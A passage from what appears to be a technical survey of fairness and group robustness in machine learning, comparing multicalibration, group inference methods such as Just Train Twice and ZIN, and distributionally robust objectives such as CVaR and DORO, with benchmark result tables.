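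Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried the scheme with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams lowered the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 groups, although the first two groups, men and women, produced all but 0.3 points of the gain. The later groups included real estate agents, office clerks and people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. The unpaid workers made up 0.2% of the data, and their error rate fell from 22.6% to 14.5%. Few people would have put them on a list based on discrimination law or known false cues. Some of the gains for tiny groups may be noise, because the exercise left out the safeguards against overfitting to the held-out data. Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

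Paying in proportion to the overall improvement encourages participants to look for large groups, because the same 15-point improvement earns ten times as much for a group with 10% of the people as for one with 1%. Companies also may not be the best organizers. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of programs and research, describes concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use the results. It also describes a call for communities to own the bounties instead.

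### Attributes, small groups and computing

The main objection to this view is that someone still chooses the groups by choosing the rules and the attributes to record. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that a decision-maker who wants to discriminate could delete the features that define a group, or fill the benchmark class with models that work badly for it. Attributes can also be left out without any intent to discriminate. If the Boston hospital had recorded its Brazilian patients only as white, no rule based on race could have picked them out. Kearns and colleagues treated race-related attributes as protected in the communities data, but acknowledged that others, such as gender, arguably should have been too. In practice, implementations of multicalibration seldom consider more than two or three protected variables, according to O'Neill and Costello (2026) in *Towards Provably Fair Machine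 Learning*.

Small groups also get weaker guarantees. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, bounds each group's excess loss multiplied by its share of the population. If that product is at most 0.01, the excess loss is at most 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.10 for one that makes up a tenth. For a group with a 1% share the limit is 1, which is no protection when the loss is an error rate. Tosh and Hsu's bounds depend on how many examples each group has, which is more informative, but a group with 100 examples still has a margin about ten times as wide as one with 10,000.

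O'Neill and Costello examined the smallest groups by sorting people into sets with identical values on every recorded variable. In Adult, a standard income dataset, most of these sets had fewer than ten members. About 37% of non-white people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. On three datasets, a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibration method all made predictions that contradicted the statistical evidence for a substantial proportion of subgroups. O'Neill and Costello's own classifier abstains when neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent with the evidence, such as when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the outcome. It was more accurate than the other methods on the cases it decided, but someone still has to decide the rest. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a yes-or-no answer, since a predicted probability of 50% would describe those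 100 people correctly.

Other recent work has made the theory more practical. *Panprediction* (2025) proves that a suitable general-purpose predictor becomes a multi-group learner if the user answers "yes" whenever its output is at least 0.5. Okoroafor determined, up to logarithmic factors, how much data multi-group learning needs. The amount grows as 1/ε², whereas earlier algorithms that could handle very large classes without listing every group and model needed about 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01, that means about 100 times less data, ignoring constants.

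Computation is a bigger obstacle. Okoroafor's general algorithm searches for a group and a model jointly, which can be intractable even when searching for either one alone is easy. Developers can use ordinary training instead if each person belongs to a limited number of groups that they can list. With ten attributes, a person belongs to at most 1,024 intersectional groups, one for each subset of the attributes. However, the theorem allows for up to about 200,000 training runs when ε = 0.01. In this case, extending the same protection from groups with a 10% share to groups with a 1% share takes about 10 times as much data, compared with 100 times under the general bound.

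Defenders of this view can reply that a class of rules is at least easier to state and to contest than a list. "Every group defined by up to four of these attributes" fits in one sentence, and critics can ask for another attribute without proving in advance which combinations suffer. The class also partly answers where to stop splitting, because a subgroup such as Black women with disabilities counts whenever the records identify its members and there are enough of them to measure. The reply is stronger for multi-group learning than for equal error rates. Requiring equal error rates across more groups can make predictions worse for everyone, whereas a multi-group learner can improve its predictions for a new group without making them worse for the others.

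No class of rules can make up for information that nobody collected. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect when a sample misrepresents a group, or supply a missing feature that would predict the group's outcomes. They suggest that a group whose error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it is a good candidate for better data collection.

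## The view that training should find the groups

Rules about recorded attributes cannot be applied when a dataset contains only inputs and labels. A collection of bird photographs, for example, may have no record of the backgrounds. Some researchers therefore guess the groups from a model's errors or learned features, a method called group inference.

Recorded groups are also expensive, because someone must label every training example, as crowd workers did for CivilComments. In *AGRO*, Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) add that the relevant attribute may be unknown or protected. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) recommends group inference for fairness problems where developers cannot observe demographics.

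Groups drawn by hand can also hide the real failure. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, give an example with photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background and a photographer's signature. Someone has divided the photographs into two groups:

| | Cats in water | Cats signed "Irma" |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Group 2 | 90% | 10% |

The rest of the cats are on grass or signed "Eric", and the dogs show the opposite pattern. The signature's link to the animal reverses between the groups, so comparing them shows that the signature is a false cue. The background predicts the animal equally well in both groups, so it looks reliable. Each group is a mixture of two sources, one with every cat in water and one with every cat on grass. Separating the sources would show that the background is a false cue too, but nobody recorded the sources.

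### Four ways to infer groups

The simplest method uses a model's mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model but stop early, before it can memorize the rare examples. They collect the training examples it misclassifies, then train a second model, repeating each of those examples a fixed number of times in every pass through the data. The method assumes that the first model relies on the false cue, so it mostly fails where the cue is misleading.

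On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of its mistakes, though only 1.2% of the training data. But the published figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model got these wrong because waterbirds in general are rare in the training data. When they removed waterbirds on water from the repeated examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from correcting a label imbalance unrelated to backgrounds.

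*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, a method for finding groups, which this line of research calls "environments". EIIL starts from an ordinary model and gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two groups. It then adjusts the probabilities until the link between the model's features and the label differs as much as possible between the groups. If the model uses backgrounds, one group should end up with the birds on their usual background and the other with the exceptions. A second stage trains a new model to use only features that predict the label equally well in both groups.

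GEORGE, the method of *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), finds groups by clustering features instead of looking for errors. It trains an ordinary model, clusters the examples of each class by the network's internal features, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. It assumes that a subclass on which the model does poorly has different features from the rest of its class. In photographs of skin lesions, where colored patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, GEORGE often split the benign lesions without patches into several clusters. This subclass turned out to contain two distinct kinds of image that the human labels had merged.

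AGRO, the method of Paranjape and colleagues, finds groups by training two networks against each other. The grouper assigns each example a probability of belonging to each group, and the other network performs the task. In alternate rounds, the task network trains to lower the worst group's loss, and the grouper changes the assignments to raise it. The grouper's inputs are general-purpose features from a pretrained network, features tuned to the task, the label, and an ordinary model's predictions. Because a large network makes almost no mistakes on its own training data, AGRO takes each prediction from a model that did not train on that example.

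Paranjape and colleagues also asked people to examine the resulting groups. They noticed that antonyms went with contradictions in MultiNLI, and that hats, sunglasses and short hair went with the "not blond" label in CelebA. None of these cues appears in the usual partitions, which is some evidence that inferring groups can reveal failures developers did not anticipate.

All four methods depend on what an ordinary model learns first. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how much this matters for groups based on mistakes. Suppose that a false cue matches the label in a share ρ of the examples, and that the first model follows the cue in all but a share ε of cases. When there are two possible labels, the share of its mistakes in which the cue is misleading is

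$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%, although such examples make up only 5% of the data. At ε = 0.2, it falls to 17%. At ε = 0.5, the model's answers are unrelated to the cue and the share is 5%, the same as in the data, so the mistakes give no information about the groups.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

In the original experiments, Just Train Twice reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. On average it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Some of that gap was probably due to tuning, because the ERM baseline scored only 72.6% on Waterbirds, well below Idrissi and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that on CivilComments, balancing the labels worked about as well as group DRO. AGRO outperformed earlier group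 inference methods by an average of 8% across the same four datasets.

Newer methods try to work without any group labels. Garg and colleagues train a classifier and divide each class into an "easy" branch of examples it classified correctly and a "hard" branch of the rest. The network then learns to predict both the class and the branch, and it can repeat the split. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) have a network estimate its uncertainty about each prediction, then retrain its last layer, weighting each misclassified example by that uncertainty. The table combines worst-group accuracies from the two papers, which took many of the older results from earlier publications.

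| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | none | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Easy and hard branches (Garg and colleagues) | none | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Uncertainty weights (Ye and colleagues) | none | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

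The Waterbirds column overstates what the newer methods achieve without group labels. That dataset's validation images have balanced backgrounds, and Ye and colleagues used half of those images to retrain the last layer. Their method therefore learned partly from data in which the background did not predict the bird type. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, so the 84.4% there is better evidence.

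Garg and colleagues also measured how well their branches matched the usual groups. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. These figures measure how much of each group the method found, but not how many other images it put in the same branch. The easy branch contained only 74% of the blond women, who outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1 in the training data. The hard blond branch could therefore contain more women than men.

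### Two worlds with the same data

No improvement in these methods can remove the need for an assumption. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this for any method that has only inputs and labels to work with. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, which stand for the shape and color of a handwritten digit. The training data look like this:

| Shape matches label | Color matches label | Share of examples |
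|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Two worlds could have produced these data. In both, the examples come in equal numbers from two unrecorded sources. The next table shows how often each feature matches the label in each source.

| | Shape, source 1 | Shape, source 2 | Color, source 1 | Color, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape world | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
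| Color world | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In the shape world, shape has a stable link to the label, while color's link varies and may disappear in future data, so a robust model should use shape. In the color world the roles are reversed, and the model should use color. Anyone who knew which source each example came from could tell the worlds apart by checking which feature's percentage changes between sources. But once the sources are pooled, shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85% of the time in both worlds. Multiplying these rates gives the shares in the first table (0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75%, and so on), so even unlimited pooled data would not distinguish the two worlds.

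Using every combination as a group doesn't solve the problem either. The group where both features match the label and the group where neither does contain the same inputs with opposite labels. A model's accuracies on these two groups must add up to 100%, so its worst-group accuracy can't exceed 50%. A developer has to decide which feature to protect against.

Lin and colleagues' theorem generalizes the example. Whenever the data contain a spurious feature, a different causal process, in which that feature is reliable, could have produced exactly the same data. A group inference method that succeeds has therefore relied on an assumption beyond the data that favors the right features. The theorem does not imply that such methods usually fail.

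The researchers then built both worlds from images of colored digits. In the test data, the unreliable feature matched the label 10% of the time. They compared EIIL with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which trains a model to use features that work equally well in every group and takes the groups as input. They also tested Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples the biased model does poorly on.

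| Method | Has the true groups | Shape world | Color world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matched IRM in the shape world, which is the standard benchmark, but did far worse than ordinary training (ERM) in the color world. The ERM model, which EIIL used as its reference, relied mainly on color in both worlds because color predicted the training labels better. EIIL treated whatever ERM had learned as spurious and trained the new model to rely on shape instead. This improved on ERM in the shape world, but in the color world ERM was already using the right feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* had earlier reported that, in a follow-up experiment, the method found useful groups only when the reference model focused on the spurious feature.

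Defenders of group inference can reply that real features are not interchangeable in this way. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a simple feature such as background color is often a poor guide to what an object is. Assuming that simple features are misleading may be a sensible default for photographs of birds, but it is less convincing for medical images, where a simple difference in brightness might be the actual sign of disease.

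### Time and place as extra evidence

Lin and colleagues address this by using additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. Their method, ZIN, learns a rule that uses only this information to assign examples to groups. It chooses the rule that makes the model's features look least stable, measured by how much a separate classifier for each group would outperform one shared classifier. At the same time, it trains the model to rely on features that remain stable under every such rule.

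Two conditions must hold for this to work, and Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, they are both sufficient and necessary:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\ \text{ for every } \rho, \qquad H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\ \text{ for some } \rho.$$

Here H is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. $X_v$ denotes the reliable features, $X_s^k$ any one spurious feature, Z the additional information and ρ a grouping rule. The left condition requires that Z add nothing about the label once the reliable features are known. The right condition requires that, for every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z reveal a change in that feature's link to the label.

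The left-hand condition explains why EIIL can go wrong. EIIL assigns each example separately, so it can put all the examples whose shape matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Shape then looks completely unreliable, even in the shape world. A grouping based on time can do this only if shape's link to the label changes over time.

Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on simulated data in which a cue matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. Given the time of each example, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy on the worst test population, almost the same as the 85.5% of IRM with the true groups. ERM scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

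ZIN also did well on real data, but its results depended on the additional information it was given. In one experiment, the task was to recognize smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. For classifying land from satellite data, location worked better as additional information (66.1%) than climate (62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate's direct connection with land cover, which violates the left-hand condition.

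Developers cannot check that condition from the data, because doing so requires knowing which features are reliable. Even the CelebA experiment may not meet it, since one of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which a smile can make more visible. ZIN requires less knowledge than group DRO, because someone can know that time is a suitable variable without knowing which cue changes over time. But that person still needs a view about what causes the label.

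### How accurate the inferred groups are

A method can raise worst-group accuracy even if the groups it finds are inaccurate, so worst-group accuracy and the groups need separate checks. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, a technique that clusters maps of what a network relied on for each prediction. Most of the study's datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with as few as ten in a minority group.

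SpRAy was almost perfect on synthetic squares with light or dark backgrounds, but it did much worse on CelebA faces with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling people. Of the 30 images it placed in one minority group, only six (20%) belonged there. When gender was the false cue for hair color, SpRAy produced no usable groups, and its clusters often followed background color. On tissue images from two hospitals, a black bar across a few images interfered with SpRAy's detection of the color difference between the hospitals.

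Even these results needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot of the data. They already knew which cue they were looking for and doubted that someone without that knowledge could have found the same groups.

The inferred group was only 20% accurate, but just 2% of the non-smiling faces belonged to that minority group, so its members were ten times as common in the inferred group as in their class. Just Train Twice works with similar or lower figures. Blond men made up 9.4% of its first model's mistakes on CelebA, and repeating those misclassified examples in training still improved results for blond men. An inferred group with a much higher share of minority examples than usual can be good enough for reweighting, but not for telling a hospital which patients its model fails.

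Inaccurate groups can also do harm. On one version of the tissue images, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true groups but lowered it to 38.6% with the inferred ones. On the watermarked faces, the inferred groups did better than the true ones, 40.8% against 4.8%. The researchers think such reversals are mostly noise from model selection, because the validation set had only two images from each minority group. Their study tested one technique under severe conditions, on very small datasets, so its figures don't apply directly to methods that train on thousands of images.

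### Group labels in validation

Most of the early methods still used group labels to choose settings, as Idrissi and colleagues also found. Liu and colleagues measured how much this choice depends on group labels for three methods that train without them. The table shows worst-group test accuracy when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation data and when they chose them by average accuracy.

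| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ERM with them, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy favors longer training and weaker regularization, which let a network memorize the rare examples. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first training run lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse when it was much shorter or longer.

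Just Train Twice can work with few group labels. It kept its accuracy when Liu and colleagues cut the labeled validation set to 119 images for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA. This makes it useful to a developer who cannot afford to label all the training data. But it does little for a developer who doesn't know the groups because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone must recognize the spurious correlation before labeling even a small set.

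Researchers have since looked for substitutes. Ye and colleagues select models by worst-class accuracy, which requires class labels but no group labels. This suits CelebA because ERM is less accurate on the rarer blond class as a whole. The method can fail when the classes are equally common. Suppose that a false cue is misleading for 2% of the examples in each class. A model that follows the cue completely is right for 98% of each class, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every misleading example wrong. A model that ignores the cue might be right 90% of the time in every group. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would still choose the first model.

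Garg and colleagues use their inferred branches for selection and report that the lowest accuracy on any branch closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. This removes the need for labels, but if the first model learned the wrong thing, the same error affects both the training and the score meant to detect it.

### Reversing the usual assumption

Researchers use Waterbirds and CelebA as benchmarks because ordinary training fails on their rare groups, so these datasets can't show how often the assumption about the first model fails. Cases where an ordinary model already relies on the right features are more informative. The color world is one such case, but it is artificial.

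Garg and colleagues' comparison includes two datasets that come closer. On the photographs of skin lesions, they measured how often a model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. For images without colored patches, ERM scored 0.922 and group DRO 0.923, so there was hardly any failure to correct. Just Train Twice lowered the score to 0.862. The other dataset asks whether a handwritten digit is below five, and eights are rare in its training data. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 92.2% for Just Train Twice, 93.7% for the easy and hard branches and 95.7% for GEORGE. An eight is unusual for its class but not an exception to a simple false cue, which fits GEORGE's assumption better than those of the other methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their own method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn.

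A decisive test would use many pairs of datasets like the shape and color worlds, but with realistic images and records. The two datasets in each pair would have the same training data but opposite reliable features, and researchers would choose every setting without using group labels. Lin and colleagues' theorem already shows that no method using only inputs and labels can succeed on both datasets in every pair. The test could still show how much damage each method does when its assumption is wrong, and whether time, place or other records prevent that damage.

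Researchers would also need to know how often the assumption is wrong in practice. They could apply group inference to datasets that nobody chose for their known failures, and have experts label the relevant groups only after training. If inference rarely made any of those groups worse off, developers could reasonably use it by default when they have no group labels. If it often did, they would need outside evidence about the cause of the errors before trusting the groups it finds.

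## The view that no groups are needed

Group inference has to produce particular groups, and they may be the wrong ones. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes training without any groups. Its example is a speech recognizer with millions of users. The recognizer may work well on average but badly for people with a minority accent, and the company usually doesn't know who has which accent or which accents to worry about. The proposed method protects every subpopulation above a minimum size at once. Developers choose only that size, such as 10% of users, and the guarantee covers any group at least that large, including groups nobody has thought of.

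### Two objectives without groups

The simpler objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level α, it is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. Suppose that ten users have losses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and seven times 0.1. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses, 0.8, and no group of two or more users can have a higher average than that. In general, if group g makes up a share p of the data and p is at least α, then

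$$L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_p(\theta)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

The first inequality holds because no set of size p has a higher average loss than the p examples with the highest losses. The second holds because widening the worst fraction from α to p only adds examples with equal or lower losses. For training, researchers use an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

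The best threshold η separates the worst fraction from the rest, and examples with losses below it have no effect on the next update.

Hashimoto and colleagues used a relative of CVaR, chi-square DRO. It minimizes the worst average loss over every population Q that is close enough to the training distribution P:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\tfrac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2\right]\le\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2,$$

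where dQ/dP is the factor by which Q raises or lowers an example's weight. For a population that consists only of a group with share α, the factor is 1/α for members and 0 for everyone else. The left side is then 1/α − 1, which is within the limit whenever α is at most one half. At α = 0.1 the left side is 9 and the limit is 81, so the method also guards against populations far more extreme than any group of the minimum size. Chi-square DRO therefore gives a looser bound than CVaR. It also gives more weight to an example the further its loss is above the threshold, whereas CVaR weights all examples above the threshold equally.

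### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had another reason to worry about small groups. Companies retrain models on data from current users, and people may stop using a product that works badly for them. A small group that loses users this way then supplies less data, so the next model works worse for it and more of its members leave.

Suppose that 1,000 new users from each group arrive in every round, and that the share of existing users who leave equals the group's error rate. If the error rates stayed fixed, a group with 10% error would settle at 10,000 users and a group with 50% error at 2,000. With ERM the rates change, because the larger group has more influence on the next model. In an extreme case, a model must predict one number for two groups of users, one at −1 and the other at 1, and its loss is the distance to the user. As soon as one group is larger, ERM's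 best prediction jumps to that group's location.

A model that starts out fair to all groups may not stay fair. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started at equal size and one linear classifier worked well for both. Under ERM, chance differences grew until the classifier lost most of its accuracy on one group, usually after about 300 rounds. Chi-square DRO with α = 0.2 kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that a group's share stays above α as long as the robust loss stays below a limit that depends on how readily users leave, but they acknowledged that this condition is hard to check in practice.

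They then tested text autocompletion in 1,000 assignments where crowd workers retyped tweets in African American or Standard American English. The workers rated the system and answered whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. Chi-square DRO raised median satisfaction for African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other dialect. The workers only copied tweets in a dialect they may not have spoken, and nobody observed users leaving. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but provides little evidence of how strong it would be in a real product.

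### Choosing the minimum size

These methods still use a partition. Soma and colleagues show that CVaR is group DRO with one group per example and a cap on each weight. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, no example can have more than 1% of the total weight, so at least 100 examples must share it. Developers no longer decide which examples to group together, but they still set the minimum number that must share the weight when they choose α.

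The minimum group size, α, determines which groups the method protects. If losses can't be negative, a group whose share p of the data is below α has an average loss of at most α/p times CVaR, so a group half the minimum size has twice the limit. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the CelebA training images. If a developer sets α at 10%, the limit for blond men is almost twelve times the limit for a group of the minimum size. Setting α at 0.85% would give them the lower limit, but the objective would then depend on fewer than 1,400 of the 162,770 images at a time.

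A developer who wants to match α to a real minority needs to know its share of the population. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating this share without collecting reliable labels for anyone. Each participant flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, a second flip determines the answer. When the question is whether the participant is female, the expected share of "female" answers is β = ¼(1 − α) + ¾α, so α = 2β − ½. If 30% answer "female", the estimated share is 10%, and no single answer reveals much about the person who gave it. But someone still has to name a group to choose the question.

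The worst-served fraction also may not resemble any social group, and its members change as the model changes. Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from those with a known history of discrimination.

### Why error rates defeat the method

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem. Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which is called 0-1 loss, and that a classifier has error rate e. The worst fraction α fills up with errors first. If e is below α, all the errors fit inside and make up a share e/α of it. If e is at least α, the fraction contains nothing but errors. Therefore

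$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

Below the cap, CVaR is the average error multiplied by a constant, so the classifier with the lowest CVaR is the one that ERM would choose. At the cap, all classifiers have the same CVaR.

In the earlier clinic example, each of the four cells of patients made up a quarter of the population, so α = 0.25 is exactly the right minimum size.

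| Model | Average error | CVaR at α = 0.25 | Error in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.215 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| S | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Q | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

CVaR selects T, which fails 80% of the older patients at one clinic, and ranks Q last, although Q's worst cell is better than any other model's. The bound is correct for every model, but it is nearly tight for T and too loose to be useful for Q. CVaR is computed without group labels, so it allows for the possibility that all of a model's errors could fall on one group, even though Q's errors are spread evenly.

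Hu and colleagues prove the same result for a family of robust objectives that includes chi-square DRO. Under 0-1 loss, the chi-square DRO objective equals e + (1/α − 1)√(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate, until it reaches 1. At α = 0.25 it reaches 1 when the error rate is 10%, so all four models score 1.

In practice, developers train classifiers on smoother losses, such as the logistic loss, which grows as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, but this does not fully solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that if a model could represent any decision rule and had unlimited data, robust training on common smooth losses would still produce the classifier with the lowest average error. They also show that, for models with a single output, any solution of robust training is a solution, or at least a stationary point, of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss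 penalizes large errors more heavily but does not take into account which errors belong to the same people.

The result may not hold for tasks in which errors differ in size. Suppose an app predicts waiting times. One model is wrong by 5 minutes for everyone, and another is wrong by 50 minutes for a tenth of users and exact for the rest. Both have an average error of 5 minutes, but at α = 0.1 their CVaRs are 5 and 50. Here CVaR reflects the fact that a tenth of users bear all the harm, provided that the training loss is the loss developers care about.

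Averaging over each user's requests can have a similar effect in classification. If 5% of a speech recognizer's commands fail, the failures might be spread evenly across users or fall entirely on a tenth of them, who then see half their commands fail. CVaR over commands is 50% in both cases, while CVaR over users is 5% in the first and 50% in the second. But grouping commands by user is itself a partition, and it requires a record of who gave each command.

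Limited models are another possible exception. A linear classifier often cannot represent the best decision rule, so it compromises, and a steeper loss can change the compromise, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. Hu and colleagues' experiments, also with linear models, were less encouraging. They made 12 comparisons in which the shares of classes or subclasses changed to the classifier's disadvantage. A robust method without groups had a lower error than ERM in two, the same in one and a higher error in nine. A version that reweighted whole classes or subclasses beat ERM in 11 of the 12. On the Adult income data, the errors were 30.4% for ERM, 30.4% for the method without groups and 19.1% for the version with groups. The test favored the version with groups, since the researchers scored it on the same groups it trained on. Their remedy for robust training without groups was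 to ask users for groups, based on classes or on when and where the data came from.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A mislabeled example usually has a high loss, so robust training without groups treats it like data from a person the model serves badly. If 20% of labels are wrong, even a classifier that always gives the true answer has a 20% error rate on the recorded labels. If training then focuses on the worst tenth of examples (α = 0.1), that tenth could consist entirely of mislabeled ones. Group DRO averages the losses within each group, so scattered labeling mistakes have less influence unless a group is small or has unusually many of them.

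*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With 5,049 training records, CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst of four groups defined by race or sex. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training, although their losses fell steadily. The researchers then repeatedly trained an ERM model and removed the 200 records with the highest losses, until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and overtook ERM. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

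The second step, flipping labels, is the stronger evidence because it changes only the noise. Records with high losses may correctly describe unusual people, so removing them could also have removed the minorities the methods are supposed to protect.

Their fix, DORO, drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy reported in *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), with 4 groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets.

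| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

The repair helped in every column, though some differences are within the margin of error. On COMPAS there was little to gain, because ERM's worst-group accuracy was only half a point below its average accuracy. Training also remained unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes through the data was 21 points for CVaR, 17 for CVaR with DORO, and 9 for ERM.

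DORO has the same difficulty as the methods it repairs, because an example can have a high loss either because it is mislabeled or because it belongs to a neglected minority. If ε is 1%, the discarded examples could include every blond man in CelebA. Zhai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst group's loss that holds despite outliers, but one term in it is 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where σ² is an upper bound on the average squared loss. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, that term is already about 3. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes limitations of both the guarantee and the algorithm.

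Li and colleagues, who proposed the coin-flip estimate, object to choosing weights by loss alone, because an example can have a high loss but no gradient, and giving it more weight then does not change the model. Their method gives weight to examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the worst-served fraction. It also uses the gradients to identify possible outliers. The method makes better use of the data, but its target is still the worst-served fraction, so α matters as much as before.

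Zhai also used group labels in validation, choosing α, ε and the final models by worst-group accuracy. Choosing models by average accuracy, CVaR or the DORO version of CVaR instead gave much worse results, and Zhai left model selection without group labels as an open problem. Selection by CVaR can fail because CVaR gives only an upper bound on the worst group's loss. A model with a lower CVaR may still have a higher worst-group loss, as T did compared with Q.

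### A comparison on CivilComments

The most recent test is in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, from January 2026. All methods trained the same linear classifier on fixed text features of the comments, so only the training objective differed. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
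| Chi-square DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
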